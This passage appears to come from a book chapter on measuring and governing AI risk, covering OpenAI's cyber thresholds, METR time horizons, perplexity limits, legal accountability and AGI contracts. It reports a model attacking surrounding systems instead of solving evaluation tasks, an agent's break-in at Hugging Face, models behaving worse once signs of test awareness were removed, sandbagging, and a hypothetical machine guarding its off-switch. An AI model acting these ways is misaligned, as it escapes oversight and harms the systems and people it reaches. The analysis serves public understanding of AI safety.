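AI companies set their own thresholds too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is about severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

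- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened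 a file, and combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Like the makers of ARC-AGI, OpenAI worried about what the model had seen in training, but it needed to know something different. Someone whose computer Astra has broken into has no reason to care whether the model worked out the attack or had practised similar ones. A model that could only repeat old attacks would be less dangerous, but that is because software companies have fixed most of the old flaws, not because the model wouldn't be thinking.

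A threshold like this is easier to check than whether a model thinks, but OpenAI writes it, runs the tests and decides what follows. Under the 2025 framework, the company was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted the big run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, saying that new safety requirements were in place. By then it was also changing the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have been right each time, but outsiders had to rely on its own account.

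### Measuring a machine in human hours

METR, the organisation that sent researchers to study the Hugging Face logs, uses a measure that covers more than one kind of danger. Its *time horizon* compares a model's success with how long people take. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records their times. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

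P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% on a task that takes a person one hour, and 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% on a 16-hour task. An employer who needed 80% reliability would give it only tasks that take a person an hour or less.

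METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few tasks of that length to distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

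METR also acknowledges other limits. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone, and a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas much office work has neither. The people whose times METR uses are often new to the code, so someone who knew it well would need less time. A model with a four-hour horizon in software could be much worse at other work, such as negotiating a lease.

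Two models could have the same time horizon on METR's tests even if one succeeds by planning carefully and the other by trying hundreds of programs until one passes the check. METR therefore can't tell from the horizon alone whether a model understands its task, and for many purposes it doesn't need to.

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI suggested using another performance measure as the basis for limits on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would set the limits mainly by *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity turns the prediction error that training reduces into a number that is easier to interpret:

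perplexity = e^(average error)

If the average error is 0.69, the perplexity is 2, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. A limit on superintelligence would therefore partly be a limit on how well a machine can predict the next word, which would fit Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that intelligence is prediction.

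The limit would be hard to apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different companies' figures are difficult to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture the improvement models get from reasoning step by step. That is a serious gap, because such reasoning accounts for much of their recent progress. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor how a model works, since it has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Results alone can't show whether this condition is met.

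### Situations nobody has tested

A test in *Path to Astra* shows why. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

This is good evidence about situations like the test, but it doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. If people gave it a million tasks, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the real tasks resemble the tests and that the model can't tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues found that some models behaved worse after the researchers removed the internal signs that the models recognised a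 test. OpenAI's framework uses the term *sandbagging* for a related problem, in which a model's results in a safety test differ significantly from its performance under real conditions.

More tests of the same kind won't solve this. Testers also need to know what a model represents while it acts, such as whether it treats a person as real or as part of an exercise. They can look for this without deciding whether the model is conscious or whether its representations amount to understanding in Searle's sense.

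OpenAI is also trying to make its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under rules OpenAI published in October 2026, models should understand what people intend and not simply follow instructions literally. The company admitted that its models don't fully do this yet. Floridi could call "understand" the wrong word here, but whether a model has grasped why a rule exists matters in practice. A model that has should follow the rule in cases its authors never imagined, whereas one that has only learned from examples may not.

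### Intent, punishment and moral status

Suppose two drivers hit cyclists, one because he was looking at his phone and the other on purpose. Even if the injuries are the same, the law treats the drivers very differently, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive. If an AI agent sends false invoices that nobody told it to send, the invoices alone aren't enough to convict anyone of fraud.

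So far, lawmakers have looked for intention in people. From 2 December, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable result. A user breaks the rule only by using a system *for the purpose* of making such images. These rules refer to the purposes of the company and the user, but only to the design, training and capabilities of the machine. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" doesn't mention intention. A malfunction qualifies if it leads, even indirectly, to someone's death.

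This leaves a gap when an agent causes harm that nobody intended or could reasonably have foreseen. The law can fill it without attributing a mind to the machine. It can make companies compensate victims for certain kinds of harm even if the companies weren't at fault, as it often does with defective products.

The threat of punishment can deter a machine that plans ahead and gives a low value to being switched off, even if it doesn't understand wrongdoing. The coffee planner, for example, would leave the switch alone if touching it made a shutdown likely enough. That threat differs from fitting a better lock on the switch, which would be a repair. But many people also think that punishment should be deserved, and a machine that can't understand that it did wrong doesn't deserve it.

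Whether a machine has moral status, meaning that people can wrong it, is a separate question. Most philosophers think the answer depends on consciousness or the capacity to suffer, and no benchmark in this field could settle whether a model can suffer. GPT-6 Astra is much better at mathematics than a dog, yet many countries outlaw cruelty to dogs, and hardly anyone thinks a dog's mathematical ability is relevant to whether people can wrong it.

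### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders tried to include machines in ethics without attributing minds to them, by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* if it is the source of a morally good or bad action. It is *responsible* only if it also has the right mental states, such as intending the result. In their example, a search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving people's lives but not morally responsible, because to the dog the search is a game.

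An artificial agent could be accountable in the same way. Blaming it would be pointless, so Floridi and Sanders suggested monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. They thought this would help when many people had each contributed a little to a program and none had done anything clearly wrong, because people could deal with the program causing the harm without searching for a culprit who might not exist.

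In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller objected that it can be dangerous to describe a computer system in a way that hides the people behind it. They argued that we should always keep computer systems tied to the people who create and deploy them. The makers of a program may not feel accountable for what it does if the program itself is held accountable.

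Air Canada has since tried something similar before a tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

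Floridi and Sanders can fairly reply that they never excused anyone. A chatbot can be the source of a mistake while the airline has to pay for it, much as a dog's owner pays when it bites. But the word "accountable" is confusing here, because it ordinarily means having to answer for what you did, and a chatbot can't do that. The AI Act doesn't call AI systems accountable. It provides for their recall and withdrawal, which are much like the responses Floridi and Sanders had in mind, but it leaves the legal duties with the companies. Their idea is useful for deciding what to do with a harmful machine, but it adds little to deciding who should pay.

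### When money or politics depends on the word

Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology depended on whether a machine was intelligent. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and the licence covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its board was to decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

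In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. A court could at least check this, but the test has little to do with intelligence in either sense. A machine that could only process insurance claims might pass if it handled half the world's claims, while one that proved important theorems but lost money would fail.

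OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the panel's verdict. In April 2026 the companies announced that these payments would run until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieved.

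Politicians have been less cautious with the word. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies are to police themselves, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures would be sensible for a company whose agents had broken into another firm, and Floridi could support them all even though he thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore it without having to argue that its models weren't superintelligent.
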